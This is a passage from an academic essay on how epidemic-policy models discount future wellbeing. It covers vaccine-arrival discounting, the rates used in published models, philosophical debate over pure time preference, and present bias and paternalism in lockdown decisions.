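The planner must also count what happens after the vaccine. Let V(t) be the value, seen from day t, of everything that follows if the vaccine arrives on that day. The chance that it arrives in the short interval dt around day t is exp(−νt) × ν dt, and V(t) too lies t days away, so its weight is exp(−rt). Adding up both parts over all days gives

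W = the integral from 0 to infinity of exp(−(r + ν)t) × [u(t) + νV(t)] dt

If normal life has a utility of zero, as in Phelan and Toda's model, and a vaccine restores normal life to everyone who is alive and well, then V(t) is zero for those people. For them, the chance of a vaccine is equivalent to a higher discount rate.

Phelan and Toda set the discount rate r at 0.05/365.25 a day, or 5% a year, and the vaccine arrival rate ν at 1/365.25 a day, which means an average wait of one year. The vaccine rate is twenty times the discount rate. Together they come to 0.287% a day, or 105% a year.

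| Time from start | Weight at 5% a year alone | Weight from the vaccine chance alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.996 | 0.921 | 0.917 |
| 180 days | 0.976 | 0.611 | 0.596 |
| One year | 0.951 | 0.368 | 0.350 |
| Two years | 0.905 | 0.135 | 0.122 |

The combined rate is two and a half to three times the medians that Michaillat and Saez found in the experimental literature, although people in the model are not that impatient. A planner can discount next year's infections steeply because a vaccine will probably prevent them.

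The vaccine term also gives the planner a reason to delay infections that restrictions cannot permanently prevent. Suppose a restriction delays an infection by 90 days, and the entire utility loss from the infection occurs on the day it happens. The delay reduces the discounted loss by 23% at the combined rate, compared with 1.2% at 5% a year alone.

Delaying infections has a drawback, however, because people who avoid infection also don't become immune. Iverson, Karp and Peri, in *Optimal Social Distancing and the Economics of Uncertain Vaccine Arrival*, modeled an epidemic in which a vaccine takes 156 weeks to arrive on average, and raised early distancing 10% above its optimal level. Some of the people who escaped infection caught the disease later, in a resurgence that also brought more deaths. With that average wait, a vaccine has only an 8% chance of arriving in any given 90 days, so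 a short delay rarely lasts until the vaccine arrives.

### A chance that changes from day to day

A constant arrival rate is convenient, but it is a poor description of how people develop vaccines. On Phelan and Toda's figures, there is an 8% chance of having a vaccine within 30 days of the start, when researchers would barely have begun their trials. Schnyder and colleagues worked out what happens with any other pattern of dates. If C(t) is the chance that the vaccine has arrived by day t, the weight of day t is

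exp(−rt) × [1 − C(t)]

They call this a generalised form of discounting. Its discount rate on a given day is r plus the chance that the vaccine arrives that day, given that it has not already arrived. Ordinary exponential discounting is the special case in which that chance stays constant.

The table shows 1 − C(t), the weight before any other discounting, for three forecasts in which the vaccine arrives after one year on average. The middle column follows one of the patterns Schnyder and colleagues studied, in which the daily chance of a vaccine starts at zero, reaches 0.27% after six months and 0.37% after a year, and never exceeds 0.55%.

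| Day | Constant chance | Chance that builds up | Known date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 180 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 1 |
| 300 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 1 |
| 730 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0 |

If the vaccine's arrival date is known, every day before it counts in full and every later day counts for nothing. Models with a planning horizon use the same weights, but someone with a short horizon ignores a danger that still exists, whereas here the danger will have passed.

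If the daily chance of a vaccine arriving grows over time, the discount rate rises with the delay, the reverse of hyperbolic discounting. A falling rate would therefore misrepresent progress towards a vaccine. Doubt about whether a vaccine is possible, however, does produce a falling rate. Suppose there is an even chance that no vaccine will ever work, and otherwise a constant daily chance of one arriving, with an average wait of one year. The implied rate starts at 0.137% a day and falls to 0.033% after two years without a vaccine, because each day without one makes it more likely that none will ever work.

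Schnyder and colleagues then asked how people would distance themselves under these forecasts. They modelled a disease with a reproduction number of 4 and measured time in disease generations, the average length of an infection. In the model, being infected is as bad as 25 generations of complete isolation. If nobody changed their behaviour, the epidemic would last about 10 generations. If people expect no vaccine, equilibrium distancing lengthens it to about 50 generations.

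When people know that the vaccine will arrive after 100 generations, they behave as if it will never come. They distance more only if the date falls within the roughly 50 generations that the epidemic would otherwise last, and the earlier the date, the more they distance. They would lose more than they gained by prolonging the epidemic to wait for the vaccine.

This threshold is less sharp when the vaccine's arrival date is uncertain. If the chance of its arrival is constant over time and the average wait is 100 generations, people distance slightly more than they would without a vaccine, because it might come early. For the same average wait, they distance more when the forecast is more precise. With an average wait of 20 generations, the most precise forecasts lead to nearly the same behaviour as a known date. Schnyder and colleagues therefore advise governments to publish vaccine schedules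 early and clearly.

Their finding helps explain why people in Phelan and Toda's model behave almost the same whether the vaccine arrives, on average, in one year or in a hundred. The population reaches herd immunity, the point at which infections decline even without distancing, after roughly 200 days, well before the average arrival date in either case. The planner's choices change much more. With the vaccine a year away, the planner restricts activity early and relaxes the restrictions gradually. With the vaccine a century away, the planner has people be more active early on than they would choose to be, and restricts them later to keep total infections from exceeding what herd immunity requires.

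### What the planner still has to value after the vaccine

A planner should weight an infection on day t by exp(−(r + ν)t), because the infection can happen only if no vaccine has arrived by then. A later vaccine does not undo the harm from that infection, so the planner should discount the harm from day t onwards at r alone.

For a short illness the distinction hardly matters. Schnyder and colleagues add a separate cost for people who are ill when the vaccine comes, since they still have one generation of illness ahead of them on average. With a constant arrival rate, the extra cost has the same effect as raising the cost of illness before the vaccine from α to

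α × (1 + ν/(1 + r))

where α is the cost of one generation of illness and both rates are per generation. Discounting an illness of that length at the combined rate divides its cost by 1 + r + ν, so the total is α/(1 + r), exactly the cost at the ordinary rate alone. For an 18-day illness and a vaccine one year away on average, the correction is about 5%.

Using the combined rate for all losses causes a much larger error when the illness is chronic. Suppose an infection causes symptoms that last ten years on average and that the vaccine does not relieve. Discounted at 5% a year, those symptoms count as 6.7 years of illness. At Phelan and Toda's combined rate they would count as 0.87 years, so the planner would ignore 87% of the harm. Phelan and Toda avoid this mistake in their model because the vaccine does not help people who are infected or dead, and the planner discounts their losses at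 r.

Deaths raise the same problem. Alvarez and colleagues assume that a vaccine and a cure arrive after a year and a half on average, so ν is 0.667 a year, and they set r at 0.05. Before the cure, each living person outside lockdown produces output w a year. After the cure, the person's future output is worth w/r, so Alvarez and colleagues add (ν/r) × N(t) × w to the planner's flow of value, where N(t) is the number of people alive. Since ν/r is 13.3, each living person outside lockdown adds 14.3w a year to the flow. Discounted at the combined 71.7% a year, that is worth 20 years of output, the same as w/r. Without the extra term, a death would count as a loss of only 1.4 years of output.

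Gonzalez-Eiras and Niepelt (2025), in *A tractable model of epidemic control and equilibrium dynamics*, simplify the problem by counting the entire cost of an infection on the day it happens and assuming that life returns to normal when a cure arrives. The value of life after the cure is then the same whatever the planner did beforehand, so it does not affect the choice of policy. This works if the cost of an infection includes the later years of illness, discounted at the ordinary rate.

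Restrictions can also have lasting effects that a vaccine does not reverse. Closing a school may lower its pupils' earnings for decades, and a bankrupt firm does not reopen when the vaccine comes. The planner should count these losses on the day of the closure, discounted at r, as with chronic illness. Alvarez and colleagues call the long-term economic damage of a temporary lockdown potentially important, but they leave it out because including it would mean tracking another quantity over time. Their model therefore understates the harm of a lockdown.

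Finally, an epidemic continues after regulators approve a vaccine, because delivering the doses takes time. Suppose that approval has Phelan and Toda's constant chance, but that people need restrictions for another 180 days while health services deliver the doses. The chance of approval then reduces the weight of later days only after day 180. The weight of a day one year from the start rises from 0.350 to 0.573, so a planner who ignores the delay gives too little weight to later costs, including the cost of prolonged distancing.

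### The rates in published models and the reasons for them

*Optimal Age-based Policies for Pandemics* (Brotherhood, Kircher and colleagues, 2026) models young and old people who choose how much time to spend at work, at leisure outside and at home. Its discount factor is 0.96 a year, or 0.99922 a week. A vaccine arrives after 78 weeks on average, and the model follows people's lives after that, including a constant benefit from being alive.

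The table compares their rates with those of the other models. All rates are continuously compounded and yearly, so a discount factor of 0.96 a year appears as 4.1%.

| Model | Discount rate | Average wait for a vaccine or cure | Combined rate | What the planner or individual discounts | Reason for the discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alvarez and colleagues | 5% a year | 1.5 years | 0.20% a day | Output and a charge for deaths | Matches an annual interest rate |
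| Phelan and Toda | 5% a year | 1 year | 0.29% a day | Utility | None given |
| Gonzalez-Eiras and Niepelt | 5.1% a year | 1.5 years | 0.20% a day | Utility less the cost of infections | None given |
| Brotherhood and colleagues | 4.1% a year | 1.5 years | 0.19% a day | Utility | None given |
| *Heterogeneous adaptive behavioral responses may increase epidemic burden* | 5% a year | No vaccine | 0.014% a day | Individual utility over 14 days | Follows an earlier model |

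The models agree closely on the discount rate, but only Alvarez and colleagues connect it to a return that money could earn. Gonzalez-Eiras and Niepelt cite Alvarez and colleagues for their discount and arrival rates. The 14-day model takes its daily discount factor of 0.99986 from Fenichel and colleagues. Because modellers borrow these figures from one another and from general economic practice, their agreement is weak evidence that about 5% is the right rate for wellbeing.

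The choice of rate has almost no effect in the 14-day model, which determines how many contacts each person makes, because the last day of the horizon still has a weight of 0.998. The cut-off after two weeks affects behaviour far more than the discount rate does, since it removes every later day from the calculation.

Brotherhood and colleagues also multiply the discount factor by each person's chance of surviving the week in the absence of COVID-19. They put remaining life expectancy at 38.9 years for the young and 12.9 years for the old, which adds about 2.6% and 7.8% a year, respectively, to their effective discount rates. The old therefore discount at about 12% a year and the young at about 7%, though both are equally impatient. A constant chance of death raises the rate in the same way as a constant chance of a vaccine, but a vaccine returns people to normal life, whereas Brotherhood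 and colleagues set utility after death to zero.

Brotherhood and colleagues also separate the discount rate from the value of life, which Alvarez and colleagues tie together. They choose the benefit of being alive so that a young person's value of a statistical life is $9.3 million. They take this figure, which the US Environmental Protection Agency uses, from the epidemic model of Eichenbaum, Rebelo and Trabandt. A researcher could change the discount factor and keep the $9.3 million by recalculating the benefit of being alive.

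These models have a separate term for the vaccine, so a planner who rejects discounting for time alone can still use them. Gonzalez-Eiras and Niepelt allow a discount rate of zero as long as there is some chance of a cure. With Phelan and Toda's vaccine arrival rate, setting r to zero raises the weight of a day one year away only from 0.350 to 0.368. The value of a death is harder to adapt because w/r becomes infinite when r is zero. The planner then has to count the years each victim would otherwise have lived, and ten lost years count as ten instead of 7.9.

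## The case against discounting wellbeing for time alone

Once a model treats the vaccine separately, its planner can set the discount rate to zero, and many philosophers and some economists think the planner should. They argue that a day of illness with the same symptoms is as bad for a person in June as in January, because the date alone is no reason to count suffering less.

### Impartiality about dates

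The philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* that, from "a universal point of view", "the time at which a man exists cannot affect the value of his happiness". Sidgwick was a utilitarian, judging actions by the total happiness they produce, and he concluded that utilitarians must care about later generations as much as about their own. The only exception he allowed was for uncertainty about how an action will affect people in the distant future, and about whether anyone will exist then.

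In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, Ramsey (1928) asked how much of its income a nation should save. He called it "ethically indefensible" to give later enjoyments less weight and blamed this on "weakness of the imagination", but gave no further argument. Later in the paper he worked out the effect of discounting anyway, using an example rate of 0.75% a year, which roughly halves the weight of wellbeing every hundred years. At that rate, an illness in June counts for 99.7% as much as the same illness in January.

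The economist Tyler Cowen and the philosopher Derek Parfit (1992) defended the same view with examples that span centuries. The philosopher Preston Greene (2023) quotes two of them in *Social bias, not time bias*. In one, a 21-year-old learns that they will soon die of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted an extra helping of dessert. Even at 1% a year, a death two thousand years away counts for about one four-hundred-millionth of a death today, so a planner in Cleopatra's time might well have approved the dessert. In the other, Cowen and Parfit state that, at 5% a year, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in four hundred years. The correct figure is about 285 million, and it reaches a billion only after some 425 years, but the result is still hard to accept.

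In *Discounting for Time*, a chapter of his book on the cost of global warming, John Broome (1992) considers a person who could live either earlier or later, a choice that frozen embryos make possible. If the timing makes no difference to how well off that person or anyone else is, it seems that neither outcome can be better. But a planner who discounts wellbeing for time alone has to prefer the earlier life. Broome finds this argument against discounting appealing but not decisive, because someone who believes in discounting can accept that the earlier life is better.

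He also admits that there is little positive argument for impartiality. Sidgwick's sentence is undeniable from a universal point of view, but a planner could ask why anyone must take that view. The philosopher John Rawls tried to give a reason by imagining people who choose principles without knowing which generation they belong to. He argued that they would refuse to favour any date, since we have no better reason to discount future people than they have to discount us. Broome replies that a constant rate applies the same rule to every generation, counting each slightly less than its parents and slightly more than its children, so Rawls's people might agree to it.

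Discounting wellbeing at a constant annual rate has the odd consequence of giving more weight to people in the past than to people now. Suppose that Shakespeare benefits from his posthumous fame, as he seems to have believed he would. At 1% a year, that benefit would count for more than fifty times as much as an equal benefit to a living person. Broome ultimately argues that utilitarianism creates a strong presumption in favor of counting all times equally, which those who want to discount have to overturn.

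### Money, death and extinction

Someone who accepts the argument can still discount money, because an extra pound does less for richer people. They can also discount for the chance that nobody will be there to benefit. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, show that this chance depends on whose welfare the planner counts.

In their model each person has a constant chance m of dying in any year, and humanity has a constant chance M of going extinct. A selfish person expects to enjoy year t only if both they and humanity survive until then, so the weight of that year is

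(1 − M) to the power t × (1 − m) to the power t

Society as a whole does not lose a year of wellbeing when one person dies and another is born. If births and deaths balance, the number of people alive in year t is the same as now unless humanity has died out, so the weight on year t is (1 − M)^t. With an individual risk of death m of 1.25% a year (an average of 80 further years of life) and an extinction risk M of 0.1% a year, the selfish person discounts at about 1.35% a year and the planner at 0.1%.

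This distinction affects epidemic models that add mortality to the discount rate, as Brotherhood and colleagues do. In their model, old people discount at an extra 7.8% a year because they may die of something else. The extra rate makes sense for an old person deciding whether to stay at home. A planner counting June's infections should not use it, because by June some of today's 80-year-olds will have died and younger people will have turned 80, leaving about as many people at risk.

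The extinction term works mathematically like the chance of a vaccine, but it is far smaller. At 0.1% a year, it gives wellbeing eighteen months away a weight of 0.9985. Broome would leave it out of the discount rate and treat extinction risk as ordinary uncertainty, which gives the same ranking of policies as long as the planner cannot change the risk.

Growiec and Prettner consider what happens when people come to believe that the risk is higher. If M rises from 0.1% to 1% a year, the weight on a benefit fifty years away falls from 0.95 to 0.61. This makes long-term investments look less worthwhile, including investments in avoiding the catastrophe itself. Growiec and Prettner offer this as one explanation for why countries spend too little on preventing pandemics.

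Growiec and Prettner call this effect impatience, which is misleading, because nobody in the example cares less about people in fifty years' time. Those people are just less likely to exist. Growiec and Prettner also allow an exception for measures that people expect to reduce the risk, and this covers many of the measures that matter. At a constant risk of 1% a year, humanity can expect another 100 years, and a measure that permanently halved the risk would add 100 more. A planner who discounts those extra years at the old 1% ignores the reduction in risk that the measure was meant to achieve.

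### Koopmans and an endless future

The economist Tjalling Koopmans found that treating all dates equally causes problems if time never ends. Arrow (1995), in *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment*, illustrates this with an investment open only to the first generation. For each unit the first generation gives up, every later generation gains a small amount. The first generation's loss is finite, but the total gain is infinite, however small the yearly return. Without discounting, the first generation should therefore give up almost everything, since for any sacrifice short of its whole income, a larger one is better.

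A more formal version, due to the economist Peter Diamond, requires that two futures which are nearly the same should rank close together. Broome explains it with a series of futures, each listing the wellbeing at successive dates:

(1, 0, 0, 0, …)
(1/2, 1/2, 0, 0, …)
(1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, …)

and so on. Each future contains one unit of wellbeing in total, so an impartial planner ranks them equally, and all of them above (1/2, 0, 0, …), which contains only half a unit. Diamond measures how far apart two futures are by the largest gap between them at any single date. By that measure the series gets closer and closer to (0, 0, 0, …), so the later futures should rank near the bottom, below (1/2, 0, 0, …). The planner cannot satisfy both demands.

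Broome blames the measure of closeness, which ignores how many dates are affected, so a tiny benefit to a million generations looks almost the same as no benefit. He accepts that an endless world might have no best plan. If people had to spread a fixed stock of resources over an infinite future, using it half as fast might always be better, but never using it would be worse than any of these plans. They would have to settle for a plan that was good enough.

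Another reply is that humanity will not last forever. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2020), in *Fundamental Utilitarianism and Intergenerational Equity with Extinction Discounting*, prove that a planner can treat generations equally if wellbeing has upper and lower limits, people who never exist count as zero, and the expected number of people who will ever live is finite. The planner weights each generation only by its chance of existing. They add that Koopmans set out to describe an individual consumer, not an ethical rule for society. Arrow reports that Koopmans preferred to treat generations neutrally.

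Greene compares the problem to dividing limited resources among infinitely many people who are all alive at once. A planner would be just as stuck in that case, and few people would solve the difficulty by caring less about those who lived farther away.

Epidemic models often add up welfare over an infinite number of days, but their losses stop growing when the epidemic ends. If normal life is given a value of zero, later days add nothing, so the total stays finite without discounting.

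### The savings a zero rate would demand

Arrow had a further objection, which does not depend on an infinite future being strictly possible. He thought that a zero rate asks too much of the people alive now, and he took some of his evidence from Ramsey. Ramsey's rule for saving, with no discounting, is

saving × value of an extra pound = highest possible wellbeing − present wellbeing

Ramsey tried his rule on a family with an income of £500 a year. In his example, a family that spends £200 has a wellbeing of 3, the highest possible level is 8, and an extra pound of spending adds 1/60 of a unit. Saving £300 satisfies the rule, because 300 × 1/60 = 5, the gap between 8 and 3. He remarked that the rule requires far more saving than anyone would normally recommend.

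Arrow gets a similar result from a model in which capital earns a constant return. With ρ as the rate of pure time preference, η as the elasticity of marginal utility and a as the return, the best share of income to save is

s = (a − ρ)/(η × a)

Under the Ramsey rule, consumption grows at (a − ρ)/η a year, where a is the return on capital, ρ is the rate of pure time preference and η is the elasticity of marginal utility. Capital has to grow at the same rate, and saving a share s of income makes it grow at s × a. When ρ is zero, the share saved is therefore 1/η whatever the return. Arrow took η to be at most 1.5, which means saving at least two thirds of all income. He concluded that ρ must be positive, and tentatively put it at about 1% a year.

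A rate of 1% does little to solve the problem Arrow describes. If capital returns 5%, people should still save 53% of their income under the formula. Cutting that share to 20% would require a pure time preference of 3.5% a year, which he does not propose. The share is so high largely because the model assumes that returns never fall and that saving is the only way to become richer. Chichilnisky and colleagues think that technical progress weakens his argument.

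Parfit replies, and Broome agrees, that if some sacrifices are too great to demand, a planner should limit them directly by setting a minimum level of wellbeing below which no generation may fall. This minimum protects later generations as well as the present one, whereas a discount rate protects whoever comes first, even when they are comfortable and their successors are poor.

Arrow also had a moral reason for a positive rate. He thought that people have duties to themselves as well as to others, and need not sacrifice themselves completely for others. Each generation may therefore give its own wellbeing extra weight while treating all later generations alike, the pattern Phelps and Pollak described with their beta-delta formula. If every generation acts this way, society saves much as it would under ordinary exponential discounting, though nobody wants to discount the future exponentially.

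None of this gives much support to a high discount rate within an epidemic. In Arrow's argument, people favour their own generation, but the people alive in January and June are largely the same. His objection to high saving also depends on returns that keep benefiting everyone who comes later. Preventing an infection early can prevent many others, but that gain ends with the epidemic. At the 1% a year he settled on, illness in June has a weight of 0.996 relative to January, compared with 0.22 at 1% a day.

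### Favouring people who are close

Most people think they may do more for their own children than for strangers. A generation could therefore count its children for more than its grandchildren, and its grandchildren for more than their descendants. Mogensen examines how far such partiality can justify a positive discount rate in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*. If concern halved with each generation of 25 years, the rate would be about 2.8% a year.

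Parfit accepted that such ties might justify some discounting, but he argued that people owe something even to the most distant stranger, so the weight should not sink towards zero, as it does at any constant positive rate. Halving it every generation would leave less than a millionth after 500 years. He also argued that family or national ties do not excuse serious harm. If fallout from a nuclear test would kill several people, a government should not move the test to another ocean so that the victims would be foreigners. Broome found this convincing and kept his rate of zero for harms and benefits to wellbeing.

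Greene goes further and argues that people respond to social closeness, not nearness in time, when they think about later generations. Cleopatra might have cared less about a stranger in 2022 than about herself, but she would hardly have cared more about a stranger in 1522 than about the one in 2022. She might well have felt socially closer to a future queen and given up dessert for her.

Researchers measure social discounting by asking people to imagine a list of the hundred people closest to them, then choose between, say, $25 for themselves and $100 for the person at a given place on the list. The amount people will give up falls steeply over the first few places and then more slowly, much as the value of a reward falls with delay. In *Social discounting outpredicts temporal discounting in intergenerational judgment*, Law, Amormino and colleagues found, with 5,801 participants, that how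 steeply people discounted for social distance predicted their judgements about future generations better than how steeply they discounted for delay.

Greene also cites experiments in which people's preference for having good things soon shrank, and in one case disappeared, when the good things went to someone else. In the other experiments it only shrank, so some concern for timing may remain. But if closeness is the reason for favouring anyone, a planner should weight people's wellbeing by closeness rather than by date. Citizens who fall ill in June are as close to their government as those who fall ill in January.

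### The same people a few months later

Greene's argument leaves room for discounting in an epidemic, because he accepts that people want their own pleasures sooner. He thinks this preference comes from having to wait. Someone might choose one cookie now over two in ten hours, but the temptation would mostly disappear if they were about to spend those ten hours unconscious and would feel that only seconds had passed. Unlike future generations, people living through an epidemic have to wait for later benefits, so a preference for sooner benefits is more plausible in an epidemic than in the cases where philosophers usually criticize it.

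Between generations, discounting raises a question of fairness, since one group gains at the expense of another that has no say. Within one life it is a question of prudence, of whether a person should care equally about all the parts of their own future. Broome keeps the two apart by proposing a different sum:

g = g₁ + g₂/(1 + r) + g₃/(1 + r)² + …

Here g is the overall good, g₁ is the good of everyone born in the first period, g₂ is the good of everyone born in the second, and so on. The discount at rate r now depends on when people are born, not on when things happen to them. Moving an illness from January to June changes this sum only if it changes how well the person's whole life goes.

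Philosophers disagree about whether a prudent person may prefer good things sooner. *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias* distinguishes people who think the preference is always irrational, people who accept it as long as it does not lead to inconsistent plans, and people who accept it even then. Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, finds it surprisingly hard to justify the common belief that some ways of caring about time are rational and others are not. Someone who ignores June when planning in January will still have to live through June, but the choice harms nobody else, so the complaint against it is weaker than the complaint against Cleopatra.

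Ramsey may have held different views on personal and public discounting. In a talk to a private Cambridge society before his 1928 paper, he said of the eventual death of the world that "its present value at compound interest is almost nothing". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023), the economist Ken-Ichi Akao suggested that Ramsey was giving his personal discount rate in the talk and a public one in the paper.

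If the costs and benefits of a restriction fell on the same people, a planner who overruled their impatience would be protecting them from their own choices. The economist Stephen Marglin held that a democratic government should follow the preferences of its living citizens. Arthur Pigou, an earlier economist, thought it should also protect the future from their irrational discounting.

In an epidemic, the costs and benefits of a policy seldom fall on exactly the same people. Suppose a restriction stops Anna from catching the disease in January, but as a result Ben catches it 150 days later. At a discount rate of 1% a day, Ben's illness counts for 22% of Anna's, so the planner records a gain worth 78% of an illness, although one person has been ill either way. An impartial planner records no gain, unless doctors have learned to treat the disease better by June. A defender of discounting could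 answer that Anna and Ben did not know in advance which of them would fall ill, and that both might have preferred the later date. But that answer holds only if they face similar risks, which is not true of the young and the old.

Discounting can also favour one group of living people over another. *“Future generations” are already here* (2012), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, calculates that with a 3% rate of pure time preference, the lifetime wellbeing of people aged 50 or more counts for twice as much as that of their children and four times as much as that of their grandchildren, many of whom are alive at the same time. Epidemic policy can have the same effect. If a ten-year-old's school closes, a harm that the child suffers at sixty counts, at 5% a year, for 9% of an equal harm to someone who is sixty now.

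## The case for one rate to predict behaviour and another to judge policy

A planner's decision not to discount future wellbeing does not change how much the public discounts it, and a model that leaves out the public's discounting will predict the wrong number of infections. Some economists therefore use people's own discount rate to predict their behaviour and a different rate to judge the result.

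With present bias, the two calculations look like this:

what people maximise: u(0) + beta × [delta × u(1) + delta² × u(2) + …]

what the planner maximises: u(0) + delta × u(1) + delta² × u(2) + …

Here u(t) is a person's wellbeing on day t. The planner could also replace delta with a factor closer or equal to 1. *Behavioral Economics in the Epidemiology of the COVID-19 Pandemic* similarly uses separate decision rules for the public and the government. People protect themselves if the cost is below a threshold that depends on social norms and their own risk. The government weighs deaths against time spent in lockdown, without discounting.

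### A plan made a week ahead

Suppose someone has a beta of 0.8 and a delta close enough to 1 to ignore over a few weeks. Staying at home for a day lowers this person's wellbeing by 1 unit that day and raises it by 1.2 units two weeks later. The choice changes with the date, as it did with the party in the earlier example. A week ahead, the person compares 0.80 with 0.96 and plans to stay at home. On the day, the person compares 1 with 0.96 and goes out.

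Economists often treat the same person on different days as separate selves with different wishes. Here the self of a week ago would welcome a one-day lockdown today, but today's self would oppose it. Today's self would support a longer lockdown, because a day at home is worth −0.04 today and 0.16 on any later day. A two-day lockdown starting now is therefore worth 0.12 and a two-week one 2.04, while a two-week lockdown starting tomorrow is worth 2.24. If the government asked this person every morning whether to lock down for that day only, the answer would always be no. A two-week lockdown would never begin either if the government asked each morning whether to put it off until the next day, because the person would always agree to the delay.

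People may not foresee that they will break their plan to stay at home. Baddeley (2019), in *Behavioural Macroeconomic Policy*, describes the types of people that the economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin distinguish, including naive people, who believe they have no present bias, and partially naive people, who underestimate it. In the example, people expect to break their plan only if they think their beta is below 0.83. Someone who believes it is 0.9 expects to compare 1.08 with 1 and stay at home, and so sees no need for a lockdown.

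A constant rate would have to exceed 1.3% a day to explain why this person goes out. At that rate, a harm one year away would have a weight of less than 1%, whereas the person gives it nearly 80%. Using delta alone both to predict behaviour and to judge policy also fails, because the planner would expect people to stay at home voluntarily and would see no reason for a lockdown.

The planner's treatment of beta matters only for some restrictions. If everyone staying home for a day brings each person more than 1.25 units two weeks later, including the protection they get from others staying home, they would all accept the restriction even on the day. If it brings less than 1 unit, they would reject it even in advance. Between those values, they would want it in advance but reject it on the day, so the planner has to choose which preference to follow.

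### Which choices should count

O'Donoghue and Rabin judge welfare by long-run preferences, so they use delta and drop beta. They treat present bias as an error because beta favours whichever day is today, and a person planning ahead would prefer not to act on it when the day comes. The planner in the example would therefore count a day at home as a gain of 0.2.

Ericson and Laibson are more cautious. They prefer the term "present-focused preferences" because "bias" presumes the behaviour is a mistake, and they consider the right welfare criterion an open question. Choices that look present-biased can have other causes, which call for different policies. Some people may go out because they doubt that staying in will keep them well. If they are right, a planner who drops beta will overestimate the benefit of a lockdown. Others may find it unpleasant to resist an invitation, so closing the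 bars has the extra benefit of sparing them the temptation.

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, look for a criterion that never overrules a person's choices. They count one option as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Because the person in the example chooses differently on different dates, the criterion does not rank staying at home against going out.

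They see no way to tell from choices alone whether to trust those made in advance or those made in the moment. An advocate of planning ahead would say that choosing in advance protects people from lapses of self-control. An opponent would say that people properly appreciate a pleasure only in the moment, and that a plan made a week earlier is too intellectual. Asking people which of their choices they want the planner to honour does not help, because they would have to answer in advance, with the same bias towards planning.

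The criterion can still put limits on the gain or loss. Bernheim and Rangel replace the usual measure of compensation with two, one large enough to satisfy the person in every situation and one too small to satisfy them in any. If the two choices in the example are the only ones that count, a week ahead the person would accept the lockdown even if it took away another 0.2 units on the day, but on the day they would want 0.04 units in compensation. The lockdown is therefore worth between a gain of 0.2 and a loss of 0.04.

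If every possible choice counts, the limits become much wider. Suppose someone with a beta of 0.8 can have a large pleasure in fourteen days or a smaller one on any earlier day. On day 13 they would accept anything worth more than 80% of the large pleasure. On day 12 they know this, so they would accept 64%. Working backwards, they would accept 4.4% today, although they would choose to wait if they could commit to it. Under Bernheim and Rangel's criterion, a pleasure two weeks away is therefore unambiguously better than one today only if it is about 23 times as large. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that with periods as short as a day, the criterion may be useful only for decisions with short horizons.

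Bernheim and Rangel suggest two ways to narrow it. A planner could ignore choices in which people misunderstood their options. Their example is American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left. In an epidemic, this could mean ignoring the choices of people who went to a party without knowing that infections had doubled. The planner could also ignore choices made step by step and keep only binding choices made all at once. For ordinary decisions about spreading consumption over time, Bernheim and Rangel prove that the best plan is then the one the person would choose at the first moment. In a lockdown, beta would give extra weight only to the first day, so the result would be almost the same as judging by delta alone.

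### A planner more patient than the public

Caplin and Leahy (2000), in *The Social Discount Rate*, argue that a planner should discount less than individuals do, even if individuals discount exponentially and never break a plan. They reason that people discount the past as well as the future. Most people would rather have finished an unpleasant task last week than have to do it this evening. So people give today more weight than next year, but when next year comes they will give it more weight than today.

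Suppose a person lives for two periods and the younger self discounts the second by a factor of 0.9, giving the periods weights of 1 and 0.9. If the older self ignores the past, it gives them weights of 0 and 1. A planner who treats the selves equally adds these to get 1 and 1.9, and so counts later wellbeing almost twice as much as earlier wellbeing. If the older self discounts the past by 0.9 too, the total is 1.9 for each period and the planner does not discount at all. The selves would agree on the relative weights only if the older one gave the past a weight of 1.11, more than the present. Caplin and Leahy find this implausible, because it would make a thirty-year-old care more about an apple eaten at the age of three than about one today.

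Caplin and Leahy use the term "dictatorship of the present" for maximising only the present self's utility. Giving later selves even a little influence changes the result. If people ignore the past and discount at 1% a day, a planner who gives each later day's self 1% as much say as today's will weight wellbeing on every day equally. Each share is small, but over a year the later selves together have 3.6 times as much say as today's self. In the stay-at-home example, today's self loses 0.04 and the self two weeks later gains 1.2, so the planner would favour staying at home if the later self had more than a thirtieth as much say as today's.

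The argument depends on how much weight people give to the past, which is hard to measure. Bernheim and Rangel point out that nobody can choose their past consumption, so any assumption about that weight is arguably untestable. Relief that a painful week is over does not show that a person thinks the pain mattered less, because they may just be glad not to have to go through it again.

### The objection that this is paternalism

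The economists Kenneth Arrow and Mordecai Kurz asked in 1970 why a government that respects people's choices between goods should disregard their choices about when to consume them. A planner who drops the present-bias factor beta, or discounts less than the public, seems to disregard those choices.

Caplin and Leahy reply that their planner has no preferences of its own and only combines what the same person wants at different times, whereas deferring to today's self overrules the later ones. They also think economists should justify respect for people's choices rather than assume it, and note that society already lets parents decide for children and discourages suicide. In their view, the main reason to leave people alone is that real governments rarely know enough to choose well for others and often have agendas of their own.

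This reply supports changing incentives more than issuing orders. Suppose half the population is present-biased, as in the example, and the other half has no present bias but faces a lower risk, so a day at home brings them only 0.9 units. Leaving aside the risk to others, everyone goes out, and the government cannot tell who is making a mistake. A lockdown would leave each person in the first group 0.2 units better off and each person in the second 0.1 worse off. A payment worth 0.05 units for staying at home would persuade the first group, who need 0.04, but not the second, who need 0.1. It would achieve the same gain without harming people who had good reason to go out.

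A government could also ask whether people want help keeping to their plans. Ericson and Laibson report that people are usually willing to pay very little to restrict their own future choices, even in experiments designed to measure this wish. This weakens the argument that people would have chosen a lockdown for themselves. Some people may refuse to pay because they wrongly expect to keep their plans, but an outsider could use that explanation to dismiss any refusal.

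### Groups whose members discount at different rates

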